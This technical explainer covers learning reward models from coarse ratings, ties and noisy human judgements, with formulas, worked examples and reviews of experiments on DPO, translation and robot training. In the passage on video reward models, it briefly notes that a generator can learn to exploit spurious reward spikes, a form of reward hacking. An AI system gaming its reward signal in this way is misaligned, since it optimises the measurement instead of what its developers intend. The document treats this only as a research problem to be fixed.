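The first assumption is the least plausible for a human teacher. Suppose again that a teacher's impressions fluctuate around an attempt's exact standard with a standard deviation of half a point. On a scale of whole numbers, an attempt with a standard of 4.0 gets a 4 about 68% of the time. Attempt C, at 4.4, is close to the boundary at 4.5, so it gets a 4 only 54% of the time and a 5 most of the rest.

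Finer scales have more boundaries, so more ratings land in the wrong class. If attempts are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 10, a teacher this vague misplaces about 24% of them with six classes, 39% with whole numbers and 63% with half points. These figures are slightly lower if the classes at the two ends are included. With the half-point scale that cut ties from 16% to 4%, the teacher misplaces most attempts, though usually by only a level or two. A misplaced rating is also a smaller mistake on a finer scale, so these percentages alone do not show which scale is best. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried, 2016) compared scales of 2 to 10 options for raters whose underlying scores ran from 1 to 100, and found that more options did not always recover those scores better.

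If some ratings are wrong, the true reward may not have zero loss. For example, if C gets a 5 and a slightly better attempt gets a 4, the rewards described by Theorem 1 rank C above the better attempt, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit that mistake perfectly.

An appendix to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* considers such errors. For a given trajectory, the expected squared difference between rank and rating splits into two parts:

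(rank − mean rating)² + variance of the rating

The reward model cannot change the variance in the teacher's ratings, so the best rank it can assign a trajectory is the mean of the ratings the teacher would give it on many occasions. If better trajectories have higher mean ratings, R4 should still learn the right order even when individual ratings often contradict it.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. It does not account for R4 drawing trajectories by their recorded classes, which contain the errors. Ranks also cannot always equal mean ratings. With two classes and a teacher who mixes them up one time in five, the mean ratings are 0.2 and 0.8, while the ranks in every draw are 0 and 1. A simulation on one task supports the conclusion, since R4 with 80% of the ratings moved by one class did about as well as the older method with 10% moved. But those errors went up or down at random,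 and the argument does not cover drift, which can give better attempts lower mean ratings.

### Averaging several raters

Mean ratings can show finer differences than the scale, but only if the raters are noisy. A hundred teachers who round without error all give both B and C a 4. If each teacher's impression fluctuates by half a point, C gets more 5s and fewer 3s than B, and their mean ratings approach 4.10 and 4.40, almost exactly their true values.

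Engineers use the same effect in measuring instruments by deliberately adding noise, which they call dither. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) contains a short proof of the effect for noise spread evenly over one step of the scale. For example, adding such noise between 0 and 1 to a true value of 4.3 and rounding down gives 5 with a probability of 30% and 4 otherwise, so the mean is exactly 4.3.

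If the noise is too small, averaging the ratings does not remove the rounding error. With fluctuations of a tenth of a point, the mean ratings of B and C are 4.00 and 4.16, a difference of about half the true gap. Rapp, Dawson and Goyal (2018), in *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements*, studied a form of dither in which a known amount is added before rounding and subtracted afterwards. They found that it helps only when the natural noise has a standard deviation below about a third of a step. The half-point fluctuations in the example exceed this threshold on a whole-number scale, but would fall far below it on a scale with only 0, 5 and 10.

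Averaging takes many ratings, though. Putting B and C in the right order with 95% probability requires about 20 whole-number ratings of each. Even if the raters could write down their exact impressions, noise would still make 15 necessary, so rounding adds about five.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) build a theory of comparisons on a similar idea, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. They code "better" as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0, and assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first item. If 80% prefer it, for example, 60% of the labels could be "better" and 40% "same". Under this assumption, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward model when data are unlimited. With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less. In this example, the variance is 0.16 if people can answer only "better" or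 "worse", and 0.06 with the mix above. But the assumption fails if everyone answers "same" whenever the difference is small, just as averaging fails if teachers all round 4.1 and 4.4 to 4.

Averaging can also reverse the order of two attempts, especially near the end of a scale. Suppose one attempt deserves a 9.8 but people's impressions of it have a standard deviation of 2, while another deserves a 9.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Impressions above 10 are recorded as 10, which lowers the first attempt's mean rating to 9.1, while the second's stays at about 9.5. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) demonstrates such reversals and shows that averaging over several rating questions does not prevent them. It recommends ordered-probit models, which estimate the underlying quality, the spread of opinion and the class boundaries together. The problem matters for R4 too,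 because its argument about errors relies on mean ratings, and ratings cluster near the top of the scale late in training.

All these calculations assume that raters err independently. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9, who are worth about 1.1. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces 20 raters to the equivalent of four, and no number of raters is worth more than five. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* reached the same general conclusion in 1985, that each further source can add rapidly less when sources depend on one another.

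Averaging more ratings does not reduce errors that all raters share. These errors are harmless if they raise the rating of every attempt equally, but not if they favour particular attempts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one possible source of such bias, changes in the raters' state caused by their working conditions. A liking for smooth movement would be another. Suppose it adds half a point to everyone's impression of B, whose arm hovers gracefully, and nothing to C. One rating of each attempt then has about a 60% chance of favouring B, the wrong one. With a hundred ratings of each, the average has a 99% chance of favouring B.

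## The mathematics of ties and forced choices

Late in training a large share of pairs are close to equal, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no place for them, because it gives only the probability that one item wins. Researchers deal with such pairs in four ways:

- They force the teacher to name a winner.
- They drop the pair.
- They label the tie half and half, by setting μ to one half in the loss.
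- They use a formula that gives ties a probability of their own.

Dropping ties was common practice in 2024. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses, and that those of Qwen2 trained on only the best and the worst of several responses. This wastes paid-for judgements. It also changes the rewards that the model learns, as do some of the alternatives.

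### Two formulas for ties

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for the limits of perception. Suppose that in each comparison the teacher gets an impression of how much better i is than j. The impression equals the true difference in reward, d = R(i) − R(j), plus a random error. If the errors follow a logistic curve and the teacher picks i whenever the impression is above zero, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Rao and Kupper's teacher picks i only when the impression is above a threshold, ln θ, picks j only when it is below −ln θ, and otherwise declares a tie. This gives

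P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(R(j) − R(i)))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(i preferred to j) × P(j preferred to i)

When θ = 1, the threshold is zero and there are no ties. Two equally good items tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half for θ = 3 and two thirds for θ = 5. At θ = 3 the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.1, which equals one just noticeable difference. In Kadokawa and colleagues' test with four-legged robots, people could not decide on about 60% of the closest pairs, which would correspond to a θ of about 4.

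Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. Davidson wanted the ratio of i's wins to j's wins to be exp(d), as it is in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's formula does not have this property. Davidson's is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

and the probability of a tie is 2ν exp(−d/2) times that. With ν = 1, equal items again tie half the time. The two formulas look much alike for small differences, but Davidson's predicts more ties for large ones. At a difference of 5 it gives 14%, against 2% for Rao and Kupper's with θ = 3.

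### How forced choices shrink differences

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyzes the case where teachers follow Rao and Kupper's model but the interface has no tie option. It assumes that a teacher who would have declared a tie picks a winner at random, and that the researchers then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Write W for the probability that i wins, L for the probability that j wins and T for the probability of a tie. The coin flips divide the ties equally, so i ends up as the recorded winner with probability W + T/2 and j with probability L + T/2. With enough data, a Bradley-Terry model reproduces these two probabilities. The difference it learns, D, is therefore the logarithm of their ratio:

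D = ln( (W + T/2) / (L + T/2) )

Putting in Rao and Kupper's formulas and simplifying gives

D = d − ln( (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(d)) )

For θ = 3 and a true difference of 1, the better item wins 47.5% of the time, loses 10.9% and ties 41.5%. Breaking the ties by coin flip gives it 68.3% of the recorded wins, so the reward model learns a difference of ln(0.683/0.317) = 0.77 instead of 1.

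When d is positive, the fraction inside the logarithm is greater than 1, so the learned difference is too small. Very small differences are multiplied by 4θ/(1 + θ)², which is 0.75 for θ = 3 and 0.56 for θ = 5. As d grows, the fraction approaches (1 + θ²)/(2θ), so the error never exceeds the logarithm of this limit, which is ln(10/6), or about 0.51, for θ = 3 and about 0.96 for θ = 5.

With unlimited data, labelling each tie as one half leads to the same learned reward as labelling it by a coin flip, because the loss for a label of one half is the average of the losses for the two possible flips. With limited data, labels of one half are better because they avoid the randomness of the flips.

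Dropping the ties has the opposite effect. The learned difference becomes ln(W/L), which is 1.47 for θ = 3 and d = 1. The remaining pairs are those where the teacher had a strong impression, so the better item looks further ahead than it is. The table shows both errors for θ = 3.

| True difference | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a tie | 48% | 42% | 25% | 11% | 2% |
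| Learned with coin flips or half-and-half labels | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 2.54 | 4.50 |
| Learned with ties dropped | 0.75 | 1.47 | 2.80 | 3.98 | 6.08 |

These figures depend on the tie model. If teachers follow Davidson's formula instead, dropping ties does no harm, because the ratio of wins is exp(d) with or without them. Breaking ties by coin flip does more harm than under the previous model. With ν = 1, it halves every difference, so the error has no upper limit.

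The assumption of coin flips matters even more. In Rao and Kupper's model, the teacher has a weak impression of which item in a near-equal pair is better. A teacher forced to choose could follow that impression and pick i whenever it is above zero. The choices would then fit the Bradley-Terry model, with no shrinkage. Thurstone's account of comparisons, in which people pick the better of two very similar items more often than chance, suggests that forced answers are not pure coin flips. Real teachers probably fall somewhere between flipping a coin and always following their impression, so the formula gives the most shrinkage to expect under Rao and Kupper's model.

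### When the size of a difference matters

The better attempt in every pair still gets the higher learned reward, because D rises with d and is zero only when d is zero. If the teacher compares every pair of attempts equally often, the learned rewards also rank the whole set in the correct order.

With fewer comparisons, the learned reward may not rank attempts correctly, because the shrunken differences are not additive. Take three attempts with true returns of 0, 1 and 2. Each step of 1 is learned as 0.77, for a total of 1.54, but a direct comparison of the first and last gives 1.61. No single reward fits all three pairs, so the formula of Liu, Ge and Zhu is exact for an isolated pair but only approximate for a larger set. Suppose the teacher compares the attempt worth 2 only with the one worth 1, and compares a fourth attempt, worth 1.95, directly with the one worth 0. The fourth attempt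 gets a learned return of 1.57 and ranks above the attempt worth 2, which gets 1.54. Such reversals affect only attempts that are nearly equal, so they do little harm.

An agent that simply seeks the highest return in a predictable task needs only the order. Most training of language models adds a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and there the sizes count. The training maximises

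average reward − β × KL(new policy, original policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the original policy gives two responses equal probability, that one is better by 1, and that β is 0.5. With the true reward, the trained policy picks the better response 88% of the time. With the shrunken difference of 0.77, it does so 82% of the time.

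A developer who notices that the policy has changed too little can lower β. This fully corrects the problem if all reward differences shrink by the same factor, as they do under Davidson's formula with ν = 1. No single β corrects it under Rao and Kupper's formula, because a difference of 0.5 shrinks by a quarter and a difference of 5 by only a tenth.

The sizes of reward differences also matter when an action can turn out well or badly. For example, a risky action might be better than the safe one by 1 in three cases out of four and worse by 2.8 in the fourth, for an average gain of 0.05. If a reward model learns each outcome from forced comparisons with the safe action, at θ = 3, the gain becomes 0.77 and the loss 2.35. The average is then slightly negative, so the agent chooses the safe action. The error would not change a decision that was less close.

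### Experiments with modelled ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested the effect on synthetic data with a known reward. Modelling ties brought the learned reward differences closer to the true ones than forcing choices did, by 0.02 for θ = 2 and 0.04 for θ = 10.

They then tried to correct for shrinkage in a real dataset without ties, Anthropic's published collection of more than 160,000 preferences between chatbot responses. The correction solves the formula for the true difference during training. With θ = 5, it raised a very small language model's accuracy on new pairs from 53% to 60%. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, not on the size of the difference, so the gain must have come from some other effect of the altered loss on training. When they applied the correction to a larger model, two language models acting as judges preferred the corrected version's responses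 in 56% and 54% of the pairs where they named a winner.

The third experiment needed ties, but no large set of human-labeled ties was available, so the researchers used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to label ties in Anthropic's collection. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the total) and Qwen2 marked 3,553 (about 2%). These were too few to affect training on the full collection, so the researchers built smaller training sets with a larger share of ties. The more ties a set contained, the more often the judges preferred the model trained with Rao and Kupper's formula to the one trained with forced choices.

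This is weak evidence about human teachers. One labeller declared four times as many ties as the other, and both numbers fit badly with the θ of 5 that the researchers used. An earlier analysis they cite found that the learned reward differences for 84% of the pairs in this collection lie between −0.6 and 2.94. Even after correcting for shrinkage, a θ of 5 predicts a tie in at least 9% of such pairs. Either 5 is much too high for these data, or the language models declare far fewer ties than people would.

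*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study, did use human ties. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of computer-generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the request, and could declare a tie. On a held-out set, a plain Bradley-Terry model, whose loss uses only pairs with a winner, gave clearly different rewards to the two videos in many tied pairs. A model using Rao and Kupper's formula with θ = 5 kept the reward difference close to zero for most tied pairs and large for clear wins. This is what we would expect if leaving out ties exaggerates small differences.

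The annotators also scored each video from 1 to 5, and Liu, Liu and colleagues observe that the annotators could still tell apart videos they had scored the same. A tie between two equal ratings is therefore weaker evidence of equality than a tie a teacher declares after seeing both items together. Treating the two kinds of tie alike would place attempts that look different, such as B and C, which both got a 4, closer together than a direct comparison would.

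Other developers of video models have since adopted similar methods. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formula, also with the parameter set to 5. *SoliReward* (2025) adds ties to Bradley-Terry training for a different reason. A reward model trained only on wins and losses can develop isolated spikes of high reward, which a video generator then learns to exploit.

### Ties in direct preference optimisation

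Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses the solution of the penalised problem in reverse. If the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β), then the policy's probabilities reveal the reward behind them:

R(i) − R(j) = β × [ ln(new probability of i / original probability of i) − ln(new probability of j / original probability of j) ]

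DPO puts the difference in reward between two responses into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. In a true tie this difference is zero, so the policy should keep the original probability ratio between the two responses.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. A language model produced 32 translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the resulting translations worse and kept the policy closer to the original model.

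Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's (θ = 3) or Davidson's (ν = 1) removed the harm. Both versions did about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original policy. In summarisation, where about 15% of the pairs were ties, another model judged the summaries against ones written by people. At one setting of β, DPO with forced ties won 59% of the comparisons, and the two versions with modelled ties won 68% and 69%. Ordinary DPO won 61% when the winner and loser were swapped in all the tied pairs, which suggests that those pairs were close to equal.

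At a true reward difference of 1 and θ = 3, a modelled tie pulls the two rewards together about 1.6 times as hard as a half-and-half label does. A win also pushes them apart about twice as hard as in the Bradley-Terry loss. As a result, the learned difference settles at the true value, instead of at the 0.77 that half-and-half labels would give in the Bradley-Terry loss.

Training on clear pairs alone gave the policy strong preferences between translations of nearly the same quality, a problem that could not be seen in the quality of the translations. On new tied pairs, the differences in reward had a standard deviation of 13, larger than the average difference of 8 for clear pairs. With Rao and Kupper's formula, the standard deviation was 1.3. *TODO* (2024) introduces another version of DPO with ties and likewise reports that this version predicts preferences better than the original.

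Chen and colleagues' tied pairs came from automatic scores and, for the summaries, from a model trained with DPO, so no person had judged them equal. The experiments show that using such pairs does no harm when the formula allows for ties. They did not test whether ties declared by people, who may have many reasons for declaring them, are as useful.

### The case for half-and-half labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that Rao and Kupper's formula is unnecessary. A reward model has to guide training and need not predict how often people declare ties. The formula also adds a parameter to tune, and a scale with five levels would need more of them. (Ordinal regression can learn such thresholds from the data, so the last objection is about convenience.)

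Their own theory assumes only that the average label, with a tie counted as 0.5, equals the share of people who prefer the first item. They call this wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption marginal unbiasedness. Their main theorem, which concerns limited data, uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. A family that fits noise easily is more likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They prove that replacing labels with finer ones never increases this complexity, provided that both kinds are unbiased and that each coarse label is a random version of a fine one. Two-level labels are therefore the worst case, and labels giving the exact share of people who prefer the first item would be the best.

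An experiment with two small language models was consistent with this. On a standard reward-model test that differed from the training data, the first model's accuracy was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with exact probabilities. The corresponding figures for the second were 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%. Most of the gain came from adding a tie as the third level. On data like the training data, each model's accuracy varied by no more than about half a percentage point across versions.

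Another experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. With 25% ties, accuracy on familiar data rose by about one percentage point in both models. On the unfamiliar test, some shares of ties helped slightly and others hurt. Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. Without them, the second model's average loss against the exact probabilities was 6.5, far worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.6. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, since a reward that is the same for everything fits such data perfectly.

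The labels in these experiments came from a large reward model, and the researchers drew them at random so that the unbiasedness condition held exactly. The results show what finer labels can do if people meet the condition, but they are not evidence that people meet it.

Whether half-and-half labels are biased depends on what the teacher would have done without a tie option. If the teacher would have flipped a coin, the condition holds. For example, at θ = 3 and d = 1, the average label is 0.68 with or without the option. Liu, Pan and colleagues would count this 68% as the true preference, while Liu, Ge and Zhu would count it as a shrunken version of the true preference. If the teacher would have followed a weak impression, the condition fails. At the same values, a forced choice favours the better item 73% of the time, and adding a tie option lowers the average label to 0.68, so half-and-half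 labels shrink the difference although forced choices do not. No experiment described here tested which case is closer to the truth by asking the same people about the same pairs with and without a tie option.

### What inconsistency reveals

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only disagreement between answers shows how large a difference in reward is. If teachers prefer D to B in 73% of their answers, for example, the difference is about 1. If they prefer D every time, their answers show only that D is better. The loss then keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, so the final predicted difference depends on when training stops and not on the teachers.

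*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that unlimited comparisons of segments, with noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the answers are perfectly consistent, they determine only the order of the segments, and in some tasks any reward that keeps this order and the zero point fits equally well. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), noisy comparisons of this kind therefore determine the best policy, as long as the teacher sees everything that happens.

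*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows with an example that a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine the best action. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of earning a prize or −10. A perfectly consistent teacher who compares the outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the agent should take the risk only if the prize is worth 11.

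In practice, a noisy teacher would hardly help with these rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the safe result to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 answers and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000, so nobody could collect enough answers to tell the two prizes apart. If all rewards were a tenth as large, people would choose the smaller prize over the safe result 71% of the time and the larger one 75% of the time, and about a thousand answers would be enough. Noisy answers can show the size of a difference in reward only when it is small enough for people to disagree. Comparisons of similar attempts are therefore more useful for this purpose, although a single answer is least reliable for those comparisons.

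A tie option lets even a consistent teacher show something about how large a difference is. If the teacher declares a tie whenever the difference is below a fixed threshold, each answer reveals whether the difference is above or below that threshold.

The argument for noise also assumes that errors become rarer as the difference between two items grows, at exactly the rate given by the formula. If a teacher errs on one answer in ten, whatever the pair, all large differences look alike. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) raises a more troublesome case. People may split evenly over a pair because the two items are equally good, or because one is much better but the other's flaw is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help to tell the cases apart.

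If some differences are harder to notice than others, a Bradley-Terry model can get the order wrong even when the majority prefers the better item in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, people prefer the best of three items to each of the others 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to see, but they prefer the middle item to the worst 88% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the middle item wins more often in total than the best one (win rates of 40% and 88%, against 60% and 60%), so the model ranks it first.

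Xing's test for such data converts each preference rate p into ln(p/(1 − p)) and adds these values around a loop of items, for example from the best to the middle one, to the worst and back to the best. A single reward can explain the data only if every loop adds up to zero. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, fail the test by more than chance would explain. Forced choices on ties can also produce nonzero sums, as the three attempts worth 0, 1 and 2 show, so a failed test does not by itself prove that people overlooked something.

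A tie option would not solve the problem of hidden differences, since a teacher who overlooks an error will sincerely call the two answers equal. Giving people more time or better tools might solve it, as might recording more than their choice. In data from a perceptual task, Xing finds that response times and eye movements carry information that the answers alone do not.

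## Experiments with simulated teachers

The formulas for coarse scales and ties predict how particular human errors affect a learned reward. To find out how much such errors matter in training, researchers replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that computes each judgement from a known reward and then deliberately adds errors. Because they know the true reward, researchers can measure how much worse the agent becomes. The program can also answer thousands of questions at almost no cost, so they can change one kind of error and keep everything else the same.

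### Coarse, noisy and skewed translation scores

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained one program to translate German into English and another to translate Chinese into English. After translating each sentence, the program received a single score between 0 and 1 and was adjusted before translating the next. The true score was BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human translator's version. The score served directly as the reward, without a reward model.

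With exact scores, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised the average score by 2.8 points out of 100 for German and 1.1 for Chinese. The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways and measured how much of this gain remained.

The researchers rounded the scores to between 2 and 11 evenly spaced levels. With six or more levels, the programs improved as much as with exact scores. Below six, the gain shrank with every level removed. With only two levels, 0 and 1, both programs still gained at least a point. If that figure is taken literally, the rounding made almost no difference for Chinese, where exact scores had produced a gain of only 1.1 points.

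Six levels are enough here because rounding errors average out over many translations, as they do with dither in measuring instruments. Suppose a change to the program improves every translation by 0.02 and the levels are 0.2 apart. Most translations keep the same rounded score, but about one in ten crosses a boundary and gains 0.2, so the average reward still rises by about 0.02. This works because the sentences differ and their true scores lie at all distances from the boundaries. The errors would not average out for attempts at a single robot task that all deserve about the same score.

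Nguyen and colleagues modeled the noise in their simulated teacher's scores on human ratings of 7,200 translated sentences, each rated by several online workers on a scale of 0 to 100. The workers agreed most about very bad and very good translations. For translations with an average rating near 50, individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 30 points. The simulated teacher drew each score from a normal distribution whose spread matched that of the workers' ratings at that level of quality.

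At this human level of noise, both programs lost about 30% of their gain. They lost nothing when the variance was a fifth as large (a standard deviation a little under half the human one). Noise did more damage than either of the other distortions. Performance fell quickly when noise exceeded the human level, although both programs still improved on their starting point.

The teacher skewed the scores by raising each one to a power ρ, which made it harsh when ρ was above 1 and generous when ρ was below 1. The programs kept at least 90% of their gain for most values between 0.25 and 4. The worst case was ρ = 4, where the Chinese program lost 35% of its gain. At that setting a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, so a mediocre translation gets almost the same score as a useless one. Skew never changes the order of two translations, so it would not affect a method that uses only the order, such as fitting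 a reward model to preferences.

In *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020) reused these distortions for an easier problem, learning from ratings which of eight finished translation systems to use for each sentence. The table gives the BLEU score of the resulting translations for three learning algorithms.

| Feedback | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | LinUCB |
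|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 35.0 | 50.1 | 48.9 |
| Five levels | 37.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Human-level noise | 37.5 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| Skew | 33.1 | 51.0 | 45.2 |

Coarse and noisy scores did no visible harm, but skewed scores hurt two of the three algorithms. (The researchers describe their skewed teacher as harsh, but the exponent they give, 0.25, makes a teacher generous under the original formula.) The eight systems' scores varied widely, ranging on patents, for example, from 8 to 62. A rater who can only tell awful from good can choose between such systems, but is much less useful for improving a system that is already good.

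In both studies, every new translation received a new rating, so the programs had little chance to exploit errors in predicted rewards. The translation results may therefore overstate how well robots would learn from imprecise feedback.

### Half-point scores with added noise

Liu and colleagues' robot experiments include a reward model. Their simulated teacher converted the true return of each attempt into a score from 0 to 10. The experiments used two simulated robots that learn to run, HalfCheetah and Ant, and an arm that presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole.

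With exact scores, their method matched an agent trained on the true reward in all four tasks, although it took longer. It also did at least as well as PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences between short segments, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many judgements. Each score covered a whole attempt of 250 or 300 steps, while each preference compared two 50-step segments.

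No person could give such exact scores, so Liu and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8 (a standard deviation of 0.63 or 0.89 points). They rounded the noisy scores to half points so that the teacher could give similar attempts the same score.

To describe how much this disturbed the order of the attempts, they used Kendall's tau-b. It compares two sets of scores for the same items by looking at every pair of items:

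τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both sets, and Q is the number in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs tied only in one set, and U is the number tied only in the other. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a value of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are in opposite orders in the two sets.

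The five attempts at pressing a button make ten pairs. On the scale with only 0, 5 and 10, three pairs tie and the other seven are in the right order, so τ_b = 7/√(10 × 7) = 0.84. In the first noisy viewing, nine pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ_b = 8/10 = 0.80. The two values are close even though only the noisy teacher made a mistake, so τ_b cannot distinguish coarse ratings from wrong ones.

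Liu and colleagues report a tau-b of about 0.8 for the smaller amount of noise and 0.65 for the larger. If the true scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, the values would have been about 0.88 and 0.83. The lower reported values suggest that the attempts' true scores were closer together, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

Once an agent has improved and the true scores of its attempts have a standard deviation of only 0.5, a noise variance of 0.4 would lower the correlation to about 0.43 before rounding, and the teacher would put 29% of pairs in the wrong order. A single correlation for a whole training run therefore does not show how unreliable the scores become near the end.

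The half-point steps were meant to allow for the human habit of giving tied scores, but they also fail to reproduce it. Take two equally good attempts whose true score is exactly 7.0. Without noise, both get a 7. With a noise variance of 0.4, each gets a 7 only 31% of the time and a 6.5 or 7.5 another 46% of the time. Across all score levels, the chance of a tie is 22%, and the chance that the scores differ by a full point or more is 41%. At a variance of 0.8, the chance of a tie falls to 16%.

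A person who gives vague scores would probably give both attempts a 7, whereas the simulated teacher usually picks one at random as the better. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of noise and provides little evidence about coarseness.

### Softer labels for close scores

With hard labels, any difference in scores counts as a certain preference. If D scores higher than B, the label μ is 1, whether D leads by half a point or by six. Liu and colleagues compared hard labels with two kinds of label smoothing, which moves labels away from 0 and 1 to reduce the effect of any single wrong label.

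Ordinary smoothing moves every label by the same amount. With the strength they chose, 0.05, the label for the winner is always 0.975. Their own method, adaptive smoothing, makes the strength α depend on the difference between the two scores:

α = 1 / (|difference| + λ)²

smoothed label = (1 − α)μ + α/2

λ is 2 in every experiment. At a difference of half a point, α is 1/2.5² = 0.16 and the winner's label is 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92. At a difference of three points, α is 1/5² = 0.04 and the label is 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98.

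With λ = 2, labels do not approach 0.5 when the scores are similar, although the paper says they do. Even if the difference shrinks to zero, α is only 1/4, so a label that starts at 1 never falls below 0.875. A tie labelled 0.5 stays at 0.5, which leaves a large jump between a tie and a lead of half a point.

The table compares the labels with the chance that the attempt with the higher score is really better. The calculation assumes all true scores were equally likely before the teacher judged the attempts.

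| Difference in scores | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Adaptive smoothing, λ = 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Actual chance, noise variance 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Actual chance, noise variance 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Adaptive smoothing moves the labels in the right direction, but the labels for small differences are still far too high. A λ of 1, just outside the paper's allowed range, would give labels of 0.78 for a half-point difference and 0.88 for a one-point difference, much closer to the actual chances at the lower noise level.

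Smoothing also limits how far apart fitting pushes two returns, whereas with a hard label it pushes them apart indefinitely. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.4 fits a label of 0.92 exactly, and a lead of 3.9 fits a label of 0.98. A three-point difference in score therefore produces a lead only 1.6 times as large as a half-point difference does.

Despite these flaws, adaptive smoothing beat both hard labels and ordinary smoothing on the running and button tasks at a noise variance of 0.4, and did only slightly worse than exact scores. At 0.8, it was still the best of the three methods on the button task but no better than hard labels on the running task, which the researchers consider easier. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

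### Choosing which scores to compare

Noise also affects the choice of attempts for the teacher to score. Liu and colleagues grouped new attempts by predicted return and took the most typical one from each group, so the teacher saw a range of quality instead of ten attempts that looked the same.

They then tested three ways of picking scored pairs for fitting the reward model. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. Entropy-based sampling favors the pairs the reward model is least certain about. Their own scheme picks one attempt at random and the other with a probability proportional to the cube of its score, so an attempt with an 8 is picked eight times as often as one with a 4. The aim is to compare good attempts with many others so that the model learns what makes them good.

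At a noise variance of 0.4, this last scheme clearly beat the other two on both tasks. Entropy-based sampling works well with a perfect teacher but performed poorly with this noise. The uncertain pairs it selects tend to have similar returns, so noisy scores often put them in the wrong order.

### The scoring screen and the human test

Liu and colleagues also had people train the button-pressing arm. The scoring screen displayed four earlier attempts for reference, two with the predicted returns closest to the new attempt's and two with the most similar movements. The program measured similarity of movement with dynamic time warping, which can match two paths even if one is slower. Users could skip an attempt they found hard to score, and they could switch to less frequent scoring once the arm had improved.

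The screen turns part of the rating task into a comparison, which people do better than rating. For example, a person can give a 6.5 to an attempt that looks like one rated 6 but ends slightly closer to the button.

The test produced a good policy from about 300 scores, but it was very small, and the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another. The test had no group without the reference attempts and no group with hard labels, so it cannot show whether the screen or the smoothing helped. The researchers also did not measure how consistently the users scored, which would have shown whether variances of 0.4 and 0.8 are realistic.

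### Ties, skipped pairs and mistakes

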